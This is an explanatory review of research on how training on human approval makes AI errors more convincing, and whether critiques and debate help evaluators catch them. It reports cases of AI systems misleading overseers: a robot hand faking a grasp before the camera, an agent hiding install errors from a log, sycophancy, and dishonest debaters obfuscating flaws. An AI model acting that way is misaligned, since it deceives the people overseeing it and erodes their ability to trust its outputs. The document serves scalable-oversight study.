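# When training on human approval produces convincing errors, and whether AI assistance catches them

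## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output, such as a helpful reply or a clear summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. It became widely known through ChatGPT.

Training on human approval rewards whatever the raters accept. On easy questions, this is nearly the same as rewarding correct answers. But on a hard question, a rater may accept a wrong answer that looks right, and training then pushes the model towards more answers like it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) called this unintended rise in convincing errors "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, and reported finding it in an experiment with human evaluators. One proposed remedy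 is to give raters AI help, such as a second model that points out faults. It is unclear whether such help improves as fast as the errors become harder to see.

### How RLHF works

The *policy* is the model that developers train and whose answers people evaluate. The *evaluator* is the person or model that decides whether an answer is acceptable. Studies of debate use the term "judge" for this role.

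*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences, often by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. Finally, the language model, now called the *policy*, generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

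The method uses a reward model because people are slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern reinforcement learning, where a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Human raters compared video clips one or two seconds long and judged less than 1% of what the policy did. OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took under an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

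The reward model gives each output a number, r. Training sets these numbers so that the differences between them match people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores should each win half the time. An output that leads by 1 should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 about 88%. The reward model is fitted only to raters' choices, so if raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting model scores the wrong answer higher. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. But mistakes that most raters share don't cancel out over many comparisons, as random ones tend to.

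RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where answers can be checked. Human approval matters much less where a complete check is easy to run. Convincing errors are a problem in the remaining cases, which are questions with no such check and programs whose tests cover only part of what they should do.

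### Correctness, human judgement and the training proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that people conflate when they describe RLHF casually. *Correctness* is what developers want. Researchers approximate it in experiments with a *gold label*, the best available verdict on an answer, which comes from a full set of tests or from experts with no time limit. *Human judgement* is what an evaluator decides, usually in a hurry. The *training proxy* is the score the policy is trained to maximize, normally the output of a reward model.

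People under time pressure take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve of answers that are assertive or long. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same biases, and the policy then learns to produce answers that exploit them. Because the biases came from people, an answer that exploits the reward model may also win people's approval.

A model can also get a high score while making errors that people easily notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that did well on an automatic score while writing barely readable summaries. When Christiano and colleagues trained a policy to play the video game Pong and collected human comparisons only at the start, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. This helps only when the person giving feedback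 can see the error.

An early example of the harder case comes from the same project. In OpenAI's post, a robot was supposed to grasp an object (a ball, according to a later paper from the company). The policy instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This doesn't require a plan to deceive. Movements that looked like a grasp earned approval, and a fake grasp may have been easier to find by chance than a real one. The developers addressed this by improving what evaluators could see, adding thick white lines to the scene so that they could judge depth. The post gives no count of how often the trick occurred, so the example can't show how common the problem was.

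Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the robot hand to illustrate a limit of their results. Their experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels depart from what people actually want, because a large "gold" reward model takes the place of the human raters. A high gold score therefore means that a larger model scored the answer highly, and the answer may still be wrong.

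### Two ways to count accepted errors

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as correct. Many papers call it the false positive rate. The *accepted-error share* is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. A simple product connects them:

accepted-error share = share of answers that are wrong × false acceptance rate

The two can move in opposite directions. The table uses invented figures for 100 answers.

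| Situation | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | False acceptance rate | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| After training: more accurate, errors more convincing | 80 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12% |
| After training: no more accurate, errors more convincing | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Before training, on harder questions | 20 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 24% |

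In the more accurate case, the evaluator has become worse at spotting errors, yet fewer errors get through because there are fewer to begin with. Since the false acceptance rate has grown by half, from 40% to 60%, the number of wrong answers must fall by more than a third, to 33 or fewer, for the accepted-error share to drop. If accuracy doesn't improve, both measures get worse. On the harder questions, the evaluator catches a larger share of the errors, but more of them still get through.

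People who rely on accepted answers care about how many of them are wrong, and the accepted-error share comes closer to measuring that than the false acceptance rate does. But anyone who wants to know whether people can still supervise the policy needs the false acceptance rate.

The false acceptance rate can rise without errors becoming more convincing. Suppose an evaluator accepts 20 of a policy's 50 wrong answers before training and rejects the other 30, which are obvious slips. If training corrects exactly those 30, and the evaluator still accepts the other 20, the rate jumps from 40% to 100% even though the remaining answers are unchanged. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculate the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators can also become less reliable as the policy becomes more accurate, because errors become rarer.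 *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in high-stakes settings, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

Volume also matters, and neither percentage reflects it. In an example from the same paper, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

An evaluator can achieve a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything. Any claim that some form of help lowers the rate therefore also needs a figure for how many correct answers the evaluator still accepts.

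### Why an accepted error does more harm in training

When someone accepts a wrong answer in ordinary use, the damage is mostly limited to the people who rely on that answer. In RLHF, the evaluator's judgment is also a training signal. If the evaluator approves a wrong answer, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and the policy produces more of them, even on questions no person has rated, because the reward model scores those too. Errors the evaluator catches get low scores and become rarer, so training tends to leave or multiply the errors people cannot detect. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe the extreme case in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

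Accepted errors reach real training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports using models to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Such errors do more harm when they are systematic, because scattered mistakes give the policy little to exploit. The paper is concerned with systematic flaws in evaluation combined with strong optimization against them.

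### Critique, consultancy and debate

A *critique* is a written account of an answer's faults, which the evaluator reads before deciding. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that critiques help because verifying a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. But a critique can be wrong, and McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

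In *consultancy*, one model or person argues for one answer before a judge, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and describe the setup as a worst-case variant of RLHF. This assignment makes it harsher than ordinary RLHF, where the policy is not told to defend errors and may be right far more than half the time.

In *debate*, two models argue before a judge, and each can expose the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a zero-sum training game in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

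### Optimization pressure and policy strength

A policy's errors can become more convincing because of optimization pressure or policy strength, and the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing the two. *Optimization pressure* is how hard training or selection pushes a policy towards high reward. *Policy strength* is how capable the policy is. They can vary independently, since a developer can train a weak model very hard against a reward model or train a strong one very little.

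Pressure can come from more reinforcement learning or from *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy produces N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often measure it by how far the policy has moved from its starting point, using KL divergence as the distance. For best-of-N the distance is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises with distance and later falls, as the policy begins to exploit faults in the reward model. They caution against comparing methods on this scale, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-N for a similar effect.

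More recent work links how much pressure is useful to the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the distance allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the distance the data can support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their gold standard is again a reward model, so the result covers faults in the proxy but not shared human blind spots.

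The effect of policy strength has received less attention. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy score and its gold score was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered two sizes and used a model as the judge, and Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy.

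### The question as two trends

In these terms, the question is how fast convincing errors grow as policies become stronger or developers optimize them harder, compared with how fast assistance improves at exposing those errors.

Assistance can help at one point in time without keeping up as policies get stronger. Suppose that unaided evaluators accept 40% of a weaker policy's errors and 60% of a stronger one's, and that critiques lower these rates to 25% and 45%. The reduction is 15 percentage points both times, so a trial at either level would count as a success, but evaluators with critiques still accept a larger share of the stronger policy's errors. For assistance to keep up, the aided rate has to stay at 25% or fall, without evaluators rejecting correspondingly more correct answers.

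There is reason to hope that the critic can keep up with the policy, because they can be the same model, so a gain in strength can improve both. Saunders and colleagues reported an early sign of this in summarization, where larger models were generally better at critiquing their own answers even though those answers were harder to fault. But their models learned by imitating human demonstrations, and nobody had optimized the answers against an evaluator. Optimization pressure acts only on the policy unless developers train the critic too, so a finding about stronger models does not carry over to a policy under more optimization pressure.

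A direct test would need human judges, some form of AI assistance, several levels of policy strength, and a policy optimized against evaluators. No published study appears to include all four, so the answer has to combine results from experiments that each lack at least one.

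## Theory: what selection for approval does to errors, with and without a critic

An idealized model of RLHF shows exactly when training makes accepted errors more common and what changes when a critic helps the evaluator during training.

### How training reweights the answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual RLHF objective. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the *base policy*, the model as it was before this training. For each prompt, training maximizes

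average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

The number β (beta) sets the optimization pressure. When β is small, moving away from the base policy costs a lot and the policy barely changes. If an optimizer solves this problem perfectly, the probability of an answer y becomes

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, training makes some of the base policy's possible answers more common and others rarer, but never creates a new kind of answer.

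Now take any trait that an answer can have, and let g be 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The paper's first theorem gives the change in how often the trait appears:

frequency after training − frequency before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's answers, so a trait spreads exactly when answers that have it carry more weight, on average, than answers that lack it. If p is the trait's frequency before training, and M1 and M0 are the average weights of answers with and without it, the change in frequency equals p(1 − p)(M1 − M0)/Z. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is, so moderate selection pressure has little effect on the frequency of an error that the base policy almost never makes.

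When β is small, the trait's frequency changes by roughly β × Cov(g, r), so the trait spreads if answers with it have a higher mean reward than answers without it. When β is large, the few highest-scoring answers dominate M1 and M0, because both are averages of exponentials. A trait with a low mean reward can then spread because a few of its examples score extremely well, even if a smaller β would have made it rarer.

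Best-of-N sampling has a parallel formula. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If no answers tie, the change in the trait's frequency is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking matters here, so an answer that wins narrowly gains as much as one that wins easily. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas real training algorithms only approximate the exponential formula.

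### The condition on the raters

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signaled. Because optimization amplifies whatever the reward favors, they trace this bias back to the people who supplied the comparisons. For a given prompt, they consider every pair of one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. When the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher mean reward than correcting ones if and only if this average is positive.

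The reward can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is very clear. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.09) because the one lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the reward favors correction. If the reward model fits the preferences imperfectly, the theorem guarantees a bias towards agreement only when the average log-odds exceeds a margin that grows with the fitting error.

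The same researchers checked how often real reward models favour agreement over correction. For each question with a planted false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the remaining majority, so the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change.

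### From agreement to convincing errors

The paper studies agreement with false beliefs, so applying it to convincing errors in general is an extension. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any bounded trait, including "wrong but likely to win approval". The 30–40% figure doesn't carry over, because it comes from questions where the user had already suggested a wrong answer. The proposed remedy is also hard to extend. It penalizes answers that agree with a belief known to be false, which requires a reliable detector of agreement. For convincing errors, the detector would have to recognize the same errors that evaluators miss.

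The extension does give a general result about false acceptance. Suppose the reward is the probability that the evaluator accepts an answer, and consider only the wrong answers to one question. Training reweights the probability of each by exp(β × approval), so wrong answers with high approval become more likely relative to those with low approval. As β increases, the false acceptance rate on that question rises at a speed equal to the variance of approval among its wrong answers. The rate therefore never falls, and it stays level only if the evaluator is equally likely to accept every wrong answer.

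In this model, the false acceptance rate rises as developers optimize harder for approval, even when accuracy improves. The same argument applies when the evaluator has a critic that stays the same throughout, because the reward is then approval after reading the critique. A fixed critic can lower the starting rate and reduce the number of errors, but it can't stop the aided false acceptance rate from rising.

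### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented figures. Before training, a policy's answers to a question fall into four groups:

- 50% are correct, and the evaluator approves of each with probability 0.8.
- 30% are obvious errors, with approval 0.2.
- 15% are persuasive errors that a critic can expose. Their approval is 0.9 without the critic and 0.3 with it.
- 5% are persuasive errors that the critic misses, with approval 0.9 either way.

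If the reward equals the probability of approval and β = 5, a correct answer has a weight of exp(4), or about 54.6, an obvious error about 2.7, and an unexposed persuasive error about 90. Multiplying each group's share by its weight and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the table.

| Situation | Correct | Obvious errors | Errors the critic can expose | Errors the critic misses | False acceptance rate | Accepted-error share |
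|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no critic | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 48% | 24% |
| Before training, critic helps evaluator | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Trained and evaluated without critic | 59.2% | 1.8% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 87% | 35% |
| Trained without critic, evaluated with it | 59.2% | 1.8% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 44% | 18% |
| Trained and evaluated with critic | 82.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 13.5% | 74% | 13% |

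Without the critic, the policy becomes both more accurate and more misleading. Obvious errors nearly vanish, but persuasive errors almost double, and the accepted-error share rises from 24% to 35%.

When the critic is used in training, accuracy reaches 82%. But the errors that the critic misses grow from 5% of answers to 13.5%, more than without any critic, because the errors it exposes no longer compete with them. They make up three quarters of the remaining errors, so the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 74%. People who rely on the answers are still better off with the critic in training, because only 13% of the answers are then accepted errors. Using the critic only for the final check gives a lower false acceptance rate, 44%, but 18% of the answers are accepted errors.

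With or without the critic, accuracy eventually falls as pressure increases. Without the critic, it peaks at about 61% when β is near 3 and drops below its starting level once β passes 9. With the critic, it peaks at about 82% near β = 6. At β = 10, errors the critic misses make up 21% of answers, and the accepted-error share is 19%, higher than before training. The critic only delays the decline because the errors it misses still score above correct answers. If it also raised approval of correct answers above 0.9, more pressure would help.

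Best-of-N does worse in this example because it uses only the ranking of the answers. Without the critic, it returns a persuasive error whenever the samples contain at least one, which happens 59% of the time for N = 4. With the critic helping to score, it returns an error the critic missed 19% of the time at N = 4, and this probability first exceeds one half at N = 14.

### What the training record can't reveal

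In the example, average approval rises from 64% to 83% without the critic and from 55% to 79% with it. A developer who sees only approval would think both runs had gone well.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that studying the training record more closely can't reveal whether accepted answers are wrong. They analyze reinforcement learning against an imperfect automated check, but the argument applies to any fixed rule that accepts or rejects answers. Such a rule could give identical verdicts in two worlds, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. Training would produce the same rewards, gradients and sampled answers in both, so no monitor that uses this record alone can tell the worlds apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct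 answers.

Moya and colleagues also show a limit of the reweighting model. If accepted errors and correct answers earn the same reward, reweighting leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In a neural network, however, a change that makes one answer more likely also affects others, so accepted errors can become more likely relative to correct answers even though both earn the same reward. Part of this effect grows with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong. In one of their simulations, accuracy and reward both improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, but accuracy fell throughout when half were wrong.

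The researchers tested this with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits, while the check covered only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint passed the check. After training on the check alone, the model gave answers on test prompts that passed 99.4% of the time but were correct only 2.2% of the time. When training also used true labels from audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, accuracy reached 95.2%. The researchers built the task to make cheating easy, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about ordinary training. The audit result is more useful because it shows that partial information from outside the evaluator can be enough to prevent the failure.

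Which errors an evaluator accepts may therefore matter more than how many. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automated checks, concludes that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce an accepted error. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones lead to plateaus or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

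### When assistance keeps up

Three quantities describe what assistance does to a policy's wrong answers:

- u is the share that the evaluator accepts without assistance.
- m is the share of those accepted errors that the evaluator still accepts with assistance.
- h is the share of the remaining errors, which the evaluator would have rejected alone, that the evaluator accepts because of the assistance.

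The aided false acceptance rate, a, is then

a = u × m + (1 − u) × h

Assistance lowers false acceptance when it removes more accepted errors than it adds, that is, when u(1 − m) is larger than (1 − u)h. The second term matters most when the unaided evaluator is already good. If u is 10%, m is 20% and h is 15%, the aided rate is 15.5%, so the evaluator would do better alone. A critique could have this effect if it mostly covers trivial faults and the evaluator assumes there are no worse ones.

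Now compare a weaker policy (subscript 0) with a stronger or more heavily optimized one (subscript 1). Assistance keeps up if the aided rate doesn't rise:

u₁m₁ + (1 − u₁)h₁ ≤ u₀m₀ + (1 − u₀)h₀

If h is negligible, this reduces to m₁/m₀ ≤ u₀/u₁, which means the share of errors that survive assistance has to fall by at least the factor by which unaided acceptance rises.

The worked example shows how a critic can improve by this measure while the aided rate, a, still rises. Before training, u is 48% and a is 30%, so with h at zero, m is 62.5%. Training without the critic raises u to 87%. Keeping a at 30% would then require m to fall to about 34%, but it falls only to 50%, so a rises to 44%. When the critic takes part in training, u reaches 80% and m rises to 92%, because training has removed most of the errors that the critic was good at exposing.

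The assistance only has to improve up to a point. The aided rate is a weighted average of m and h, so if both stay at or below the original aided rate, the aided rate can't rise above its original value, however persuasive the errors become. In the example, this would mean a critic that lets through at most 30% of the errors that fool an unaided evaluator, even after training has selected for errors that get past it.

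The condition for the accepted-error share is looser, since a policy that makes half as many errors can tolerate twice the aided rate.

### Errors outside the evaluator's view

The size of m depends on why the evaluator accepts an error. Sometimes the evaluator can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what a policy does. These evaluators rate the behavior based on what they believe probably happened, so RLHF maximizes how good the behavior looks under that belief.

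In their example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. When the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that omits the package looks better than one that shows an error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

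The general result rests on simple bookkeeping. *Overestimation* is the average amount by which behavior looks better than it is, and *underestimation* is the average amount by which it looks worse. Then

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

When the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each optimal in only one sense, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. The gap between apparent and true value is therefore larger for the first policy, so the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, a term that here requires no intention to deceive. They call reduced underestimation *overjustification*, meaning that the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. For instance, an agent whose evaluator is too suspicious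 of silent logs may produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

When answers are either right or wrong and an evaluator either accepts or rejects them, overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises approval without raising accuracy, accepted errors must become more common, wrongly rejected answers must become rarer, or both. A rise in approval alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

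The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, that raters compare options consistently apart from random noise, and that the evaluator doesn't know what the policy has learned to do. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not be misled by the silent log, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. Real evaluators fall between these two cases. They can learn that silence is suspicious, but usually only after someone has uncovered a few hidden failures.

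One remedy is to make the reward model account for what the evaluator can't see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. The correction requires a precise account of what the evaluator believes after each observation, which nobody has for a real person. Even with such an account, some feedback fits several different goals. AI assistance is a more direct remedy if the critic can see what the evaluator can't. A critic with access to the agent's commands can report that error messages were redirected, but a critic with only the log has to guess, even if it is much more capable.

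### Errors that nobody can locate

Even a critic who sees all the evidence may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to show where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The hope was that two debaters could settle a very large argument by following only the disputed branch, step by step, to a claim that a judge could check. The tests uncovered a strategy that defeats this method. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal flaw that neither side can find, which is now known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

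Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is believed to be infeasible. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by picking a threshold and claiming that no factor lies below it and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably pick the false one, round after round, could factor the number. Each narrower range the debaters check almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater looks right.

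Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. But they constructed similar arguments for all the physics questions they used. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. After many rounds, either the claim under dispute happens to be true, or the debater has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

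The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest and dishonest ones can look the same. In both cases one side claims the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore, and the other disagrees. Spot checks almost never find a flaw. In some of the honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure about individual steps, which the researchers considered unreasonable. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that only many flaws could overturn it.

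In the decomposition, obfuscation can keep m near 100% however capable the critic is. It also weakens the idea that pointing out an error is easier than making one, which holds when the error is confined to a single line but not when it is hidden among thousands of plausible steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond with a form of debate that no longer requires the critic to locate the flaw. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses the same amount. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim, and in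 the last round a human judgment replaces the estimate.

Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true but the whole argument no chance. The prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. Without knowing where the flaw is, it will usually pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so a dishonest prover gets little reward.

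But an estimator can give the same reply to a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two assumptions to guarantee that an honest prover wins. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly (*provability*). The argument must also be *stable*: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority takes errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of q subclaims that must all be true has ρ = q, so longer chains of reasoning are less stable.

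Both assumptions protect honest provers from losing. The guarantee against dishonest provers needs neither. When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This keeps false acceptance low but means that some correct answers are rejected. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, and the researchers suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for them.

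The result is also some way from a training method:

- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, with a cost not too far above the prover's. But the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.
- The bound on that cost grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With three subclaims the factor is about 1,500, and with ten it is about ten billion.
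- The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is on the order of a thousand.
- The guarantee covers average behavior over many questions and treats the final human judgment as correct, so it doesn't remove blind spots that people share.

An earlier version's main theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it and still proves that obfuscation need not defeat every form of debate. Experiments are needed to establish whether models trained with such a protocol would behave as the theory predicts. Existing debate experiments show some gains in judges' accuracy, but they used simpler rules.

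### Critics that share the policy's mistakes

A critic can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. This is a particular worry when the critic and the policy are the same model, but using a different model as the critic helps less than it might seem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if different companies built them. To see how this could affect m, suppose that a critic is wrong on 20% of the questions that the policy gets wrong. It would endorse the policy's wrong answer on about 7% of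 those questions if its wrong choices were random, and on 12% if they matched the policy's 60% of the time.

A model's similarity to the model it is judging also affects its verdicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine models judge free-form answers without access to the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

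The same study compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, policy strength has two opposing effects on m. A stronger critic understands more and should catch errors that a weaker one would miss, but it also shares more blind spots with an equally strong policy. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

Adding more critics is at best a partial solution. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, so an eight-to-two vote is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also coincided with those of a different kind of automated judge. Its data can't show whether the cause is shared blind spots or something else, such as unstated conventions among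 the human raters who supplied the reference scores.

These correlations may overstate the problem for critiques. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured overlap on multiple-choice questions that each model answered for itself. A critic that reads someone else's worked solution has more information, and may notice a bad step that it would have taken itself.

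## A controlled experiment with human evaluators before and after RLHF

The theory predicts that optimizing for approval raises the false acceptance rate, but not by how much with real models and people. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people accepted wrong answers much more often.

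### The meaning of unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues set two conditions for unintended sophistry. The developers must have used ordinary rewards, data and prompts, with none chosen to steer the model towards misbehavior. The errors must also mislead people, not only inflate an automatic score. "Unintended" refers to the developers' aims, so the term doesn't imply that the model plans to deceive anyone.

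Earlier examples were usually either unintended or misleading, but not both. A boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly for points, which nobody intended but anyone watching could see. Other researchers deliberately produced misleading models, for instance by prompting a model to deceive people or training it to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues call this *intended sophistry* and question whether findings from it apply to ordinary training.

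Meeting both conditions is hard because the policy trains against a proxy and never encounters the human evaluators. If what it learns also works on people, approval should rise more than correctness, and evaluators should make more mistakes and accept a larger share of wrong answers.

### Tasks and models

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 English words). Each question originally has four options, and three to five people with no time limit determined which one is correct. The researchers kept only the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. The policy had to choose one of the two and argue for it.

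The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers started with Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 531 answers and arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues. For programming, they started with DeepSeek-Coder and fine-tuned it on 2,148 reference solutions. They then used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the first policy on 8,525 questions and the second on 2,165 programming problems.

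### Three training rewards

The researchers trained the question-answering policy twice, with a different reward model each time. The *task-specific* reward model learned from an earlier debate study in which people judged answers and accompanying arguments without a time limit. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' replies. Developers widely use these votes to rank models, so they are a natural source of feedback for an ordinary training run.

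The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. A pilot study showed that people often checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The substitute therefore gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as easier if more samples from the initial policy passed it.

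The researchers later compared this reward with the evaluators' verdicts. Passing the two tests correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with a person's verdict at 0.49. These figures support the claim that the reward resembles human checking, though the gap between 0.59 and 0.49 is modest. The programming run is also more a simulation of RLHF than an instance of it, because no part of its reward was learned from human ratings.

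### The evaluators

Thirty-five people judged answers to questions and ten judged programs. The first group were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The second group were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. The researchers had hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and gave each person ten practice items. They dropped people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than typical recruits.

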